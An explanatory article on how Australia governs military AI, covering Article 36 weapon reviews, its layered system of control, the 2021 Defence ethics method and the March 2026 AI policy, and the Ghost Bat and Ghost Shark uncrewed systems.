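# Military AI in Australia: the Defence ethics method, AUKUS Pillar II and policy on autonomous weapons

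## How Australia reviews and controls its weapons

Military artificial intelligence (AI) in Australia ranges from office automation software to armed, uncrewed aircraft and submarines. The Department of Defence and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), together known as Defence, want AI for logistics, surveillance, targeting and strike. The government has committed more than A$10 billion to uncrewed and autonomous systems, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, a chapter of a January 2026 committee report. The best known of these systems are the Ghost Bat aircraft and the Ghost Shark submarine. The department's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), has also worked on the ethics of military AI. Its 2021 report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), proposes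 tools for managing ethical risk, but it presents the findings of a workshop, not official policy.

Other countries spend more, but Australia is of interest because of its government's position on autonomous weapons. The government holds that states need no specific ban on these weapons for now if they uphold the law they have already accepted. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) quotes this position from a 2019 government paper. How Australia applies that law to its own weapons therefore matters a good deal.

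### The law and the levels of autonomy

The relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how the parties to a war may fight. Two of its rules cause most of the difficulty for machines. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that strike civilians and fighters indiscriminately. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect beforehand that the civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

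A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, but the usual ones all exclude a drone that a remote pilot flies and fires.

The Australian Army sorts machines into four levels, which the research institute RAND Australia described in evidence to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a chapter of a 2024 committee report:

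| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Remote operated | Controls the machine from a distance |
| Automatic | Remains in the decision loop |
| Autonomic | Tasks or supervises a machine that works within the loop |
| Autonomous | Starts the loop, after which the machine acts independently |

A human *in* the loop must approve each engagement, while a human *on* the loop supervises and can intervene. The Army's top level requires neither after launch. RAND added that the American, British and Chinese scales look similar but each "differs to some legally significant degree", so a label used by one country may not have the same legal meaning in another.

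### The Article 36 review

Australia is a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty leaves the procedure to each state.

Australia turned the duty to review weapons into an internal order. The Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) required personnel to involve Defence's lawyers at every formal decision point for a new or "materially modified" weapon, and required a legal review before the weapon entered service. The instruction ran until July 2023, but Defence described the same practice to Parliament in 2024.

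The reviewers are weapons-law specialists in what was then the Directorate of Operations and Security Law, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2024 submission to the parliamentary *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23*. They may work in one stage or several. They first decide whether the item is a weapon. They then record its technical details and its normal use at the time of evaluation, and test both against the legal principles in the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons. For this test, papers that Defence released with its 2020 instruction cite the rules of Additional Protocol I on unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects, proportionality, precautions and the natural environment. They then list treaties from the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on explosive projectiles to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

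Defence told the inquiry that it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully. A weapon that is lawful only in some settings is harder to deal with. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Sanders (2024), a former Army legal officer now at the University of Queensland, points out that someone must then enforce the limits at later stages, through rules of engagement and targeting directives, and that weapons that rely on AI will need more detailed limits than others do.

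A review describes a weapon only as it was when tested. That is usually enough for a bullet, because the lawyers want to know how often it hits at a given distance. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know whether the software reliably identifies objects from sensor data, and whether it aborts when something else enters the area of likely harm. New software can change both answers. The Human Rights Commission, drawing on a 2023 House of Lords report, warned that a review could rapidly become inaccurate if the weapon learns from new data in service.

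Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, told *The Australian* in 2026 that designers mostly avoid building autonomous weapons that learn from live engagements, because they recognise the risk (*Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban*). More ordinarily, a developer retrains or replaces the model between missions, and the released text of the 2020 instruction does not settle whether a retrained model counts as a "materially modified" weapon. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Army's site for professional discussion, asked Defence to publish a trigger for new reviews of AI decision-support tools already in service. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) called the single review at acquisition too narrow for autonomous weapons and wanted legal review to run through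 design, procurement and use.

Australia has tried to work on such problems with other governments. It hosted a first expert meeting on legal reviews of autonomous weapons in Sydney in March 2023 and a second in April 2024. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that experts from eight states attended the second: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They discussed the role of industry, the security of the systems, and how much states should tell one another about their reviews. The report also acknowledges that the practice of reviewing weapons remains "far from universal". Government experts presented their national practices at a third meeting in Geneva in March 2025 (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The meetings build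 a community of like-minded lawyers, but states share information voluntarily and are not bound by the discussions.

### Nine stages of control

The review is one part of what Australia calls its system of control. Australia presented this system in 2019 to the experts who discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty forum in Geneva. The idea is that people control a weapon at many points in its life, so that control does not depend on one person at the trigger. Sanders gives the example of a rifle. Before a soldier fires, the government has chosen to buy that rifle, testers have confirmed how it performs, instructors have trained the soldier, and commanders have set the conditions for shooting.

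The example below is an imagined drone that circles over a battlefield, searches for emissions from air-defence radars and dives on the radars it finds. The nine stages have Australia's names for them, as listed by Devitt and Copeland, but the decisions are illustrative.

1. *Legal and policy framework.* Ministers decide that the ADF may acquire such a weapon, for use against radars and never against people.
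2. *Design and development.* Engineers define which signals count as a target and what must make the drone break off a dive.
3. *Testing, evaluation and review.* Testers measure how often the drone mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one. Lawyers carry out the Article 36 review and clear it for open country only.
4. *Acceptance, training and certification.* A senior officer accepts the drone into service with that limit, and crews learn what it cannot recognise.
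5. *Pre-deployment selection.* Planners choose it for an operation over a piloted aircraft.
6. *Weapon use parameters.* They fix the search area, the hours and the permitted type of radar.
7. *Pre-deployment certification and training.* Crews rehearse with the software version they will take with them.
8. *Strategic and military controls for the use of force.* Under the rules of engagement, a commander weighs the likely civilian harm across the whole search area against the value of destroying a radar there, takes legal advice and orders the launch.
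9. *After-action evaluation.* Analysts compare what the drone struck with what the planners expected, and send the faults back to the earlier stages.

Between the eighth and ninth stages, the drone finds and destroys a radar without anyone approving the strike. Sanders accepts that suitable design choices and deployment controls could make such a strike fully lawful, even if no human intervenes after the decision to deploy.

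Suppose, though, that an hour after launch a bus full of civilians parks beside the radar. The commander's proportionality assessment was still sound, because it is judged on what could be foreseen at the time. But Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody is watching, so the civilians' safety depends on the break-off rule from the second stage and the tests from the third. If the software cannot recognise the bus, the remedy within the system is to bar the drone from places where a bus might turn up. Sanders describes this kind of control, in which people programme or deploy the weapon so that it cannot strike where nobody can adequately assess the relevant factors. It would work well at sea or in a desert, but much less well near a town.

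Sanders finds no published standard for how often the drone must break off correctly before a reviewer may call it lawful, and regards setting one as a policy decision that Australia still has to make. She worries that Defence could adopt the system superficially and change nothing, because the nine stages largely describe what a modern military already does. She is also concerned that, with responsibility spread over so many people, each may assume that legal compliance is someone else's problem. She still judges the system favourably overall, calling it a "useful scaffold" to which Australia must now add specific standards.

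### The parliamentary inquiry

The Defence Subcommittee of Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade heard arguments about autonomous weapons in 2024, during its inquiry into the Defence Annual Report 2022–23. Defence told the subcommittee that existing international law regulates these weapons from development to use, and that the layered system of control manages the risks.

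The Australian Human Rights Commission, a statutory body, disagreed on several counts. It called Article 36 reviews a critical safeguard but said they "lack both transparency and accountability". No mechanism enforces the requirement if a state fails to conduct a review, and no state has to disclose the results. Outsiders therefore have to trust that Australia reviews its weapons in good faith. This objection is hard to answer. It applies to all weapons, but it matters more for autonomous ones because much more of the legal judgement has to be made during the review, before the weapon is used.

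The Commission also said that AI can arguably never comply with proportionality, however far the technology advances, because it cannot understand the intrinsic value of human life. It doubted that a machine could recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, or tell a fighter from a civilian when only their conduct distinguishes them. The ADF's 2020 concept paper took the opposite view, that autonomous systems may one day be able to comply with IHL and would then be preferable to human operators.

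The "never" claim is weaker than it looks because it would count only against a drone that did its own weighing. Under the system of control, a commander does the weighing and the machine carries out the result, so the dispute is over how long the commander's judgement remains valid after launch. The Commission's point about recognising surrender does not depend on the philosophical argument, and testers can check it.

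The Commission also feared a "responsibility vacuum". A court can convict a commander for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known of it and did nothing, but the Commission thought few commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough to meet that test. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the subcommittee that IHL is a "sufficient foundational basis" for AI, though many rules may need fresh interpretation. He granted that sometimes no individual will have had the intent that criminal law requires, but said that the state that chose to use the system is then responsible.

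This reply covers only half of the complaint. State responsibility means that a government answers for the breach and owes reparation, but it does not put any individual on trial, and the Commission wanted an individual held to account. Despite this confidence in the law, the research group that Liivoja leads told the same inquiry that Defence's policy on AI "has been confused and convoluted" and asked for more transparency about who is responsible for it.

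The subcommittee sided with Liivoja and Defence. In the Parliament of Australia's chapter, it concluded that IHL, and Article 36 in particular, is adequate, and that state responsibility would fill any gap left by individuals. It "strongly urges" Defence to keep meeting its review obligations, and said Defence would need ways to test AI before it enters service, designs that reduce over-trust in machines, and training in the systems' limits. It did not address the Commission's best objection, because it did not ask Defence to publish any part of its reviews. In 2015, however, a Senate committee quoted by Devitt and Copeland had doubted that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons and recommended that Australia support an international regulatory regime.

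The subcommittee announced the end of its inquiry in November 2024. In August 2025 the Parliament of Australia's *Government Response* page still listed no reply. Parliament's follow-up report, *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2023–24* (2026), recommended that the government ensure that regulation of Defence's autonomous systems is "fit for purpose" and has due regard for IHL. The government may decline these recommendations.

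### Does a human in the loop help?

The Commission's main recommendation was that every arm of the military keep an *informed* human in the loop when using autonomous weapons. This person would actively scrutinise the machine's suggestions and know about automation bias, the tendency to trust such suggestions over one's own judgement. The Commission would prohibit any lethal system that cannot work this way, including the imagined radar drone. It thought Australia was resisting any such rule, and cited a 2022 strategy in which the Army called the human decision-maker the slowest element in decision-making.

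Baker doubts that requiring a person to approve each shot would work. The person would need a reliable communications link to the weapon, and with such a link, he says, "you might just as well use a remotely piloted system". He adds that nobody really knows whether a human in the loop would improve outcomes, or whether automation bias would cancel the benefit. In his view, the commander or operator makes the ethical choice, and the question is whether the weapon does what that person decided.

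The Commission could accept his first point, about usefulness, and welcome a rule that pushes the ADF towards remotely piloted weapons. But an enemy can disable those weapons too by jamming the link, which is a large part of why militaries want autonomy. His second point is stronger. The Commission anticipated the problem, as its word "informed" shows, but it bases its case for the informed human on principle rather than trials, and telling people about a bias is far from enough to rid them of it.

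The same difficulty arises when software only recommends a target and a person gives the order, even though a human is in the loop by any definition. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to accept or refuse a target proposed by an ally's AI. It cites reports that Israeli personnel approved suggestions from a system called Lavender after about twenty seconds; Israel's military disputes the reporting and says its systems aid human analysis. The article proposes modest remedies, such as a second officer's approval for riskier strikes and a fixed set of questions from the legal officer. It notes that Defence's AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles, but that no published Australian doctrine yet defines the standard the commander has to meet.

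## The 2021 ethics method and the 2026 Defence policy

Defence scientists tried to turn ethical principles for military AI into working procedures before the March 2026 policy. Plan Jericho, an innovation program of the Royal Australian Air Force, began planning a workshop in 2018. DSTG and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, which brings together Defence, companies and universities, joined the planning in early 2019. The workshop ran in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019 and drew 104 people from 45 organisations, including BAE Systems, Boeing, several universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. DSTG published the resulting method in 2021.

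### How the workshop chose its topics

Participants sat at eight tables, each of which discussed a different use of AI, from weapons to personnel management. They wrote hypotheses, meaning claims about what a military ought or ought not to do with AI, and searched online for evidence on either side. They posted both on a website called BetterBeliefs, where others voted on the hypotheses and rated the evidence. Devitt and colleagues report that 56 of the 104 attendees used the site. Those 56 posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and cast 964 votes. A hypothesis had to meet four thresholds to survive:

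- *Weight of evidence above 7.* Good supporting evidence raises this score and refuting evidence lowers it.
- *Degree of belief above 0.8.* This is the share of voters who agree with the hypothesis.
- *More than 2 items of evidence.*
- *More than 11 contributors.*

For example, if 10 of 12 voters agree with a hypothesis, the degree of belief is 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83, and the hypothesis passes the belief test. If only 9 agree, the degree of belief is 0.75 and the hypothesis fails.

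Because refuting evidence cancels supporting evidence, a hypothesis with strong evidence on both sides scores near zero. The thresholds therefore favoured claims that participants already agreed on. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it was most likely to exclude the hardest ethical questions in war, because informed people disagree about them.

Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that the data were patchy and came from a single workshop. The 964 votes average fewer than twelve per hypothesis, so the contributor threshold alone may have removed many hypotheses. The organisers assigned no table to command because it overlapped with the other subjects, despite "significant evidence" that AI will affect command most. Devitt also had a commercial interest in the website. She had co-designed it at Queensland University of Technology and was chief executive of the company that held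 the licence. She declared this to participants, and Defence paid nothing for the trial.

The organisers then combined the surviving hypotheses with advice from Defence and with existing ethics frameworks. This gave them twenty topics under five headings, which they call facets:

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command, education |
| Governance | How do people control it? | Human factors, transparency, confidence, scope, resilience, effectiveness, integration |
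| Trust | What makes it trustworthy? | Safety, testing and evaluation, misuse and other risks, supply chains, sovereign capability (less reliance on foreign suppliers), data subjects (the people whose data it uses), authority pathway (software that guides targeting decisions) |
| Law | How can people use it lawfully? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | How do people record what it does? | Accountability, explainability |

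Devitt and colleagues posed questions rather than adopting a single set of principles because the existing sets conflict. Under the topic of confidence, they explain why a percentage score on a screen can mislead. An image classifier's score shows how well an object fits the categories it has learnt, but not whether the object belongs to any of them. Software trained to recognise only tanks and trucks might label an ambulance a truck with a high score. Under the topic of command, they warn of "moral crumple zones", a term for operators who take the blame when a whole system fails.

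### One scenario and three tools

The method includes a checklist, a risk matrix and the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) formally applied the method for the first time, to an imagined command system that lets one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles. They modelled the system on Allied IMPACT, a research prototype that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built together. In a 2018 exercise, the prototype let one person manage 17 vehicles that would normally need about 68 people.

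They wrote seven scenarios of ethical risk. In one, a commander wants to clear a building where a drone has seen suspicious activity. A ground robot goes in and finds no people, only toys and children's books, so the system labels the occupants as likely children. Soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters, because of reported gunfire and glimpses of adult-sized figures. The system gives no confidence rating, but the commander assumes the label is reliable and has another robot release tear gas. Fighters come out shooting and cause casualties.

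Gaetjens and colleagues used only an adapted version of the checklist, so the entries below are illustrations. The checklist has six parts, and a project team could answer them like this:

1. *Describe the military context.* Troops must clear a building that may hold fighters, children or both.
2. *Explain the decisions that the AI supports.* It labels the occupants, and a commander decides what force to use.
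3. *Explain how the AI works with its operators and what prevents misuse.* The commander sees the words "likely children", without a confidence rating or a warning that the robot saw nobody. Writing this down should expose the flaw.
4. *Explain the ethical frameworks.* The team names the principles it has followed, such as Australia's civilian AI ethics principles.
5. *Employ subject-matter experts.* A human-factors specialist asks whether commanders will over-trust the label, and a military lawyer asks about the tear gas.
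6. *Verify and validate.* Testers send the robot into rooms that they have arranged to mislead it.

The lawyer in the fifth part would have a serious objection, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, to which Australia is a party, forbids tear gas and other riot-control agents as a method of warfare. That would probably rule out gassing suspected fighters during an armed conflict. Gaetjens and colleagues treat the gas only as a non-lethal option and do not list law among the main topics for the scenario. A team that relied on the two topics in the law facet could easily miss the problem too.

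The second tool, the risk matrix, has a row for each activity in the project and eight columns:

| Column | What the team enters | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | The work it is doing | Teach the system to label a building's occupants |
| Ethical issue | The issue the work should address | Commanders may trust a guess drawn from toys |
| Risks | The risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses the issue | High |
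| Actions | Specific steps | Display the evidence and a tested confidence rating |
| Timeline | When | Before the first field trial |
| Outcome | The intended result | Commanders can tell a guess from a sighting |
| Assignee | Who must do it | Lead software engineer |
| Status | Progress so far | Not started |

The matrix's main merit is that it puts a name beside each problem. The risks column is less satisfactory because it measures danger to the *project*, so a team could rate a threat to civilians as low if it seemed unlikely to delay the software. In Devitt and colleagues' completed example, the benefit of removing bias is a lower risk to the project, for instance through more support from stakeholders.

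The LEAPP is for larger programs whose ethical risk is above "a certain threshold", which Devitt and colleagues never specify. If a "high" in the matrix were enough, the contractor for the command system would have to write one. The plan would describe the system's setting and decisions, much as the checklist does, and answer the five facet questions. It would also name the legal and ethical experts, set the design milestones for testing, and explain how the contractor will supervise subcontractors, such as the supplier of the robot's vision software. Defence could use the plan to prepare an Article 36 review. Lawyers would learn which tests the contractor intends to run and could ask for others, such as one in a room full of toys and armed adults, while the design is still easy to change.

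Gaetjens and colleagues call the method "comprehensive and effective", though Devitt helped to write both the method and their paper. They also found it hard to apply. Twenty topics were too many for one person to examine fully in about eight weeks, so they proposed rating each topic from 1 to 3 for risk and spending the most time on those rated 3. The method gave terms such as "governance" and "accountability" unusual meanings but had no glossary. They asked for guidebooks that explain the three tools in more detail, with an example for each step, and for a more direct link between the tools and the facets. The accountability topic covered record-keeping but not who should answer for a bad outcome. They also wanted the law facet to be broader.

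### Athena AI, and whether the tools became compulsory

Software developers used parts of the method on Athena AI, a product that marks people and objects an operator must not attack. It looks for civilians, signs of surrender or injury, and protected symbols such as the red cross. Roberson, Devitt and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *A case study on developing trustworthy autonomous systems*. A former ADF legal officer wrote scenarios of difficult targeting decisions. Ethicists, lawyers and engineers then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months and a risk matrix at every project milestone.

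This shows that a company can fit the matrix into ordinary development, but it is much weaker evidence that the method makes software safer. The paper reports no error rates and leaves a "robust review" of the design to later tests. One of its six authors worked for Athena AI and four for Trusted Autonomous Systems, which helped design the product's legal and ethical support. The project was also not an independent trial of the method, because it began in 2018 and some of its practices became part of the method.

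There is no public record that Defence made the tools compulsory. In 2021 they were still under internal review, and the sample LEAPP carried a notice that it had not been approved for official use. The sample referred contractors to an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" but gave four Xs in place of its document number. Defence planned to consult industry before considering the LEAPP for contracts. A year later, Roberson and colleagues argued that responsible design across the defence industry "will require mandates", for instance in the rules for acquisition and testing. Individual contracts may since have included a LEAPP or something like it, but Defence has not announced a general requirement.

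### The March 2026 policy

The Australian Department of Defence's official rules on AI are in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which has a 2025 copyright date but came out in March 2026. The policy fills a gap left by the Australian government's 2024 policy on its own use of AI, which excluded Defence. It covers AI for fighting and administration, including the most advanced general-purpose models, from research to decommissioning. It applies to the Department of Defence, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, follows its own AI ethics framework.

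The policy has three obligations. Defence must use AI lawfully, follow five principles, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. It is internal policy, not legislation, and it sets no penalty for a breach. The principles are as follows:

- *Accountable.* People use informed judgement, and every outcome has an identifiable official who answers for it.
- *Bias and harm mitigation.* Designs allow people to detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they could reasonably anticipate.
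- *Explainable.* People can trace how the system's inputs relate to its outputs.
- *Human-centric.* Defence considers the planned, likely and potential effects on people.
- *Reliable and secure.* The system performs well in defined uses, resists interference and has provisions for failure.

Most of the practical duties fall on the Accountable Officer, the official who answers for an AI capability at its current stage. This might be the capability's manager or its design authority. The role passes to someone else when the system moves to a new stage, for example from acquisition into service. First, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the successor. Both must record the handover. Officers may delegate tasks but not their accountability, and everyone remains answerable for their own earlier decisions.

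The Accountable Officer must also make sure the system has a suitable "control model", which describes how people and machines share the work. The policy's examples include a human in or on the loop, and teams made up only of machines. It does not specify which uses of force require which model, so an officer could choose a human in the loop for a strike system, as the Human Rights Commission wants, but does not have to.

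The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, established in 2024, oversees the use of AI within Defence. It develops ways to monitor compliance, trains specialists and coordinates AI strategy. Defence also expects it to accelerate the use of AI, so it has to both promote the technology and check it. Outside Defence, parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can examine the results.

### What changed between the method and the policy

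The 2026 Defence policy addresses several of the 2021 questions. It requires legal compliance, traceability and testing, and it establishes, at least in part, who is responsible. Gaetjens and colleagues had urged Defence to write an accountability framework, and the Accountable Officer role is the start of one. In the building scenario, the officer who brought the command system into service would have had to record that it gave no confidence ratings, so an investigator would have a name and a document to start from.

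That partly fills the Commission's "responsibility vacuum", but accountability inside a department is not criminal liability. Gaetjens and colleagues had also asked how much a commander must understand about a machine's recommendation before it is fair to hold them accountable for following it. On this question, the policy calls only for training in proportion to the risk.

The 2026 policy does not include the checklist, the matrix or the LEAPP. Defence drew the policy's principles from Australia's civilian AI policies, and the policy does not list the 2021 method among its related documents. The largest practical loss is the LEAPP, because the policy covers the duties of Defence's own personnel and does not specify an equivalent plan for contractors to write. The policy also does not treat sovereign capability, supply chains and de-escalation as separate topics, as the 2021 method did.

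Defence has not published procedures for some of the duties in the policy. It has released no form for handovers, no criteria for choosing a control model, and no standard for how well a system must perform in tests. Allied software makes handovers harder, because an Australian officer cannot document a limitation that a partner has kept secret. Gaetjens and colleagues noted that the countries behind Allied IMPACT did not fully disclose their components to one another. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a 2026 special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, identify the division of responsibility between allies as an open problem.

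### Is adoption outrunning governance?

Critics of the policy mostly accept its principles and object to what is missing. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) describes it as closer to "a statement of intent". The article notes that the policy relies on testing as a key control but gives no testing protocol, although military AI can behave unpredictably in the field. It also finds little about how the Army, Navy and Air Force will carry out the policy, who will pay for it or how compliance will be reported. American and British policies, by comparison, came with implementation plans.

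Aina Turillazzi, a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University, argues more broadly in *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (The Strategist, 2026) that the rules have not kept pace with planned spending. She notes that the government plans to spend A$14–19 billion on theatre command and control and A$12–15 billion on uncrewed systems. She proposes points in a crisis at which software must wait for human review, audits of high-stakes decisions, and a public list of decisions that Australia will not automate. Her longer brief, *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* (2026), adds that audits need enough technical experts inside Defence.

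The headline overstates the spending figures, which are plans and do not show that Defence has already fielded AI without adequate rules. Turillazzi also misreads Article 36, which requires weapons reviews, as requiring human judgement in targeting. The missing standard for commanders that The Cove described is better evidence for her conclusion. Defence is still reviewing its doctrine, and neither its targeting manual nor its manual on the law of armed conflict fills the gap. The proposal for audits is sound in any case, because without them nobody outside the chain of command can tell whether officers are following the policy.

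Other critics worry that the rules will be too strict. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* supports the risk-based approach but asks how traceability and accountability will work in electronic warfare, the contest to detect, jam and protect signals. The concern is plausible, because when a jammer adapts by itself within moments, a person has little time to understand why it adapted. Detailed guidance on what records are enough would help developers here too.

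Defence has not replied to these critics point by point. The closest it came was in August 2026, when the officials Paul Robards and Andrew Seedhouse appeared on a trade podcast. Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* reports them as saying that officers remain personally accountable for every decision and that AI should show commanders the source data behind each option. Experimental systems operate on test ranges with physical limiters, and office systems stay in isolated computing environments until they pass vetting. The officials accepted that this makes Defence slower than the AI companies. These precautions are sensible, and some of the details may have to stay secret, but the officials' account does not include the standard a system must meet to leave the test range.

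In April 2026 the Australian Department of Defence listed only the policy on its AI governance page. It does not appear to have published any implementing guidance since, though it may have issued some internally.

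## Autonomous aircraft, submarines and the AUKUS trials

The MQ-28A Ghost Bat and the Ghost Shark are the best-known machines to which Defence will have to apply its 2026 policy. The Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed aircraft, and the Ghost Shark is an uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV). Both can carry weapons and are moving from prototypes into production. Defence has revealed a fair amount about what they carry but very little about which decisions their software is allowed to make.

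### The Ghost Bat

Boeing Defence Australia makes the Ghost Bat, a collaborative combat aircraft that first flew in February 2021. It extends the sensors and weapons of a crewed plane and reduces the risk to pilots. Its range is more than 3,700 km, according to The Star's *Australia orders operational Ghost Bat drone for military after weapons test* (2025).

In December 2025 the government committed about A$1.4 billion to make the aircraft operational (Defence Ministers, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025). Boeing (2025) put its contract at A$754 million for seven aircraft, including development and support. The A$1.4 billion also covers new sensors, command systems and ground infrastructure. An earlier A$399 million paid for the first three Block 2 aircraft and for work on sensors and autonomy (Shephard Media, *Australia pumps more money into the MQ-28A Ghost Bat programme*).

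| Version | Numbers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 8 built | Test aircraft |
| Block 2 | 3 ordered in February 2024, 6 in December 2025 | First aircraft in ground tests in February 2026 |
| Block 3 | 1 ordered in December 2025 | In development, with a larger wing and an internal weapons bay |

The air force is on a path to ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028, according to Arthur's *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026). Ministers call the six newest Block 2 aircraft operational and the Block 3 a prototype, but AIN's *full speed ahead ghost bat* (2026) treats Block 3 as the first operational version and dates the first operational deliveries to 2028.

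Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, each at a tenth of the crewed aircraft's cost. Boeing is confident it can reach that price. The A$754 million contract can't be used to check this, because it covers development and support as well as the aircraft themselves.

### Who authorised the missile shot

On 8 December 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera Test Range in South Australia. Boeing (2025) described the sequence:

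1. The Ghost Bat took off, as did an E-7A Wedgetail (a crewed radar and command aircraft) and an F/A-18F Super Hornet (a crewed fighter), each from a separate location.
2. An operator on the Wedgetail took charge of the Ghost Bat.
3. The Super Hornet joined the Ghost Bat in formation, then identified and tracked the target.
4. All three aircraft shared the targeting data.
5. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position.
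6. The Wedgetail authorised the engagement, and the Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 missile.

The permission to fire therefore came from a person on board the Wedgetail. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the Chief of Air Force, confirmed this the next day in Defence Ministers' *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), saying that the aircraft's "custodian" on the E-7 gave it the authority to engage and fire. Neither account covers the custodian's orders from more senior commanders.

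In what Boeing called an "autonomous weapon engagement", the Ghost Bat flew and positioned itself, but a crewed fighter found the target and a human approved the attack. The test showed that the three aircraft could pass a target between them and that the missile worked. It did not test whether a Ghost Bat can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner by itself, and one planned shot cannot show how often the system would fail.

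The aircraft has since dropped a bomb as well. In December 2026, Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) described how a Ghost Bat flew itself to a suitable release point and hit a designated target on the ground. A Boeing employee at the ground control station authorised the release. This is normal in a company's test, but in service Defence would need someone in the military chain of command to give that authorisation.

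Later versions will operate further from the people in charge. Block 3 adds a datalink that works beyond the line of sight, and Boeing's planned upgrades would let the aircraft carry two air-to-air missiles or four small bombs internally (D'Urso, 2026, *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat*). If an enemy jammed that link after a commander had approved an attack, an armed Ghost Bat might return to base or finish the attack. Defence and Boeing have not explained publicly which it would do. The degree of human control depends more on that choice than on whether the aircraft is called "autonomous".

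### The Ghost Shark

Anduril Australia, the local arm of an American defence company, makes the Ghost Shark. The government has committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet, part of up to A$5.8 billion for uncrewed undersea warfare over the decade, according to Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026). The government has not said exactly how many vehicles the fleet will have, though Defence Minister Richard Marles spoke of "dozens" when he announced the purchase in September 2025. In October 2026 Conroy said that vehicles were "rolling off the line at an increasing rate" and reaching the Navy, but he did not say how many or whether any were ready for combat.

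For years officials described the Ghost Shark's purpose only as surveillance, reconnaissance and strike. On 19 October 2026 they unveiled three payloads: sea mines, supply caches and a swarm of Altius-600 aerial drones. *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026) calls the drones loitering munitions, meaning that they can circle before diving on a target. Ministers used the blander term "uncrewed aerial vehicles". Video shows a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026, *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*). The drone launch took place during a test at sea (Linnemann, 2026, *„Der Ghost Shark hat jetzt Zähne“*). Defence has not published the test results.

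Nobody can watch over an underwater vehicle continuously, because seawater absorbs radio waves. Very low frequencies reach a little way down, but they carry little data and need an enormous transmitter ashore, so the vehicle cannot reply the same way. Sound carries much further but travels at only about 1,500 metres a second, so a supervisor 30 km away would wait 40 seconds for a reply. The sound link would also carry too little data for live video, and the reply could give away the vehicle's position. The vehicle can come up and raise an antenna, but enemy radar might then detect it.

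In October 2026, British companies demonstrated two partial remedies for unreliable underwater communications off San Diego (Newsroom America, *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play*, 2026). One company's software predicts how well sound will carry in a given stretch of water, which makes supervision somewhat easier. Another's lets a group of underwater vehicles divide tasks with less central direction when communications fail, so the mission depends less on supervision.

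A submerged Ghost Shark must therefore navigate, avoid obstacles and handle faults without help. People choose the mission, the area and the payload before it leaves, and any later decisions they make should depend on the payload. Aerial drones have to launch from the surface, where the vehicle could raise a mast and contact its operators, so Defence could require human approval for each launch. It has not said whether it does, or whether a person must also approve each drone's target. Mines offer no similar opportunity, so a commander would probably have to approve the minefield before the vehicle sailed. A conventional mine then explodes without further human approval. Navies have used such mines for well over a century, so only the uncrewed delivery is new.

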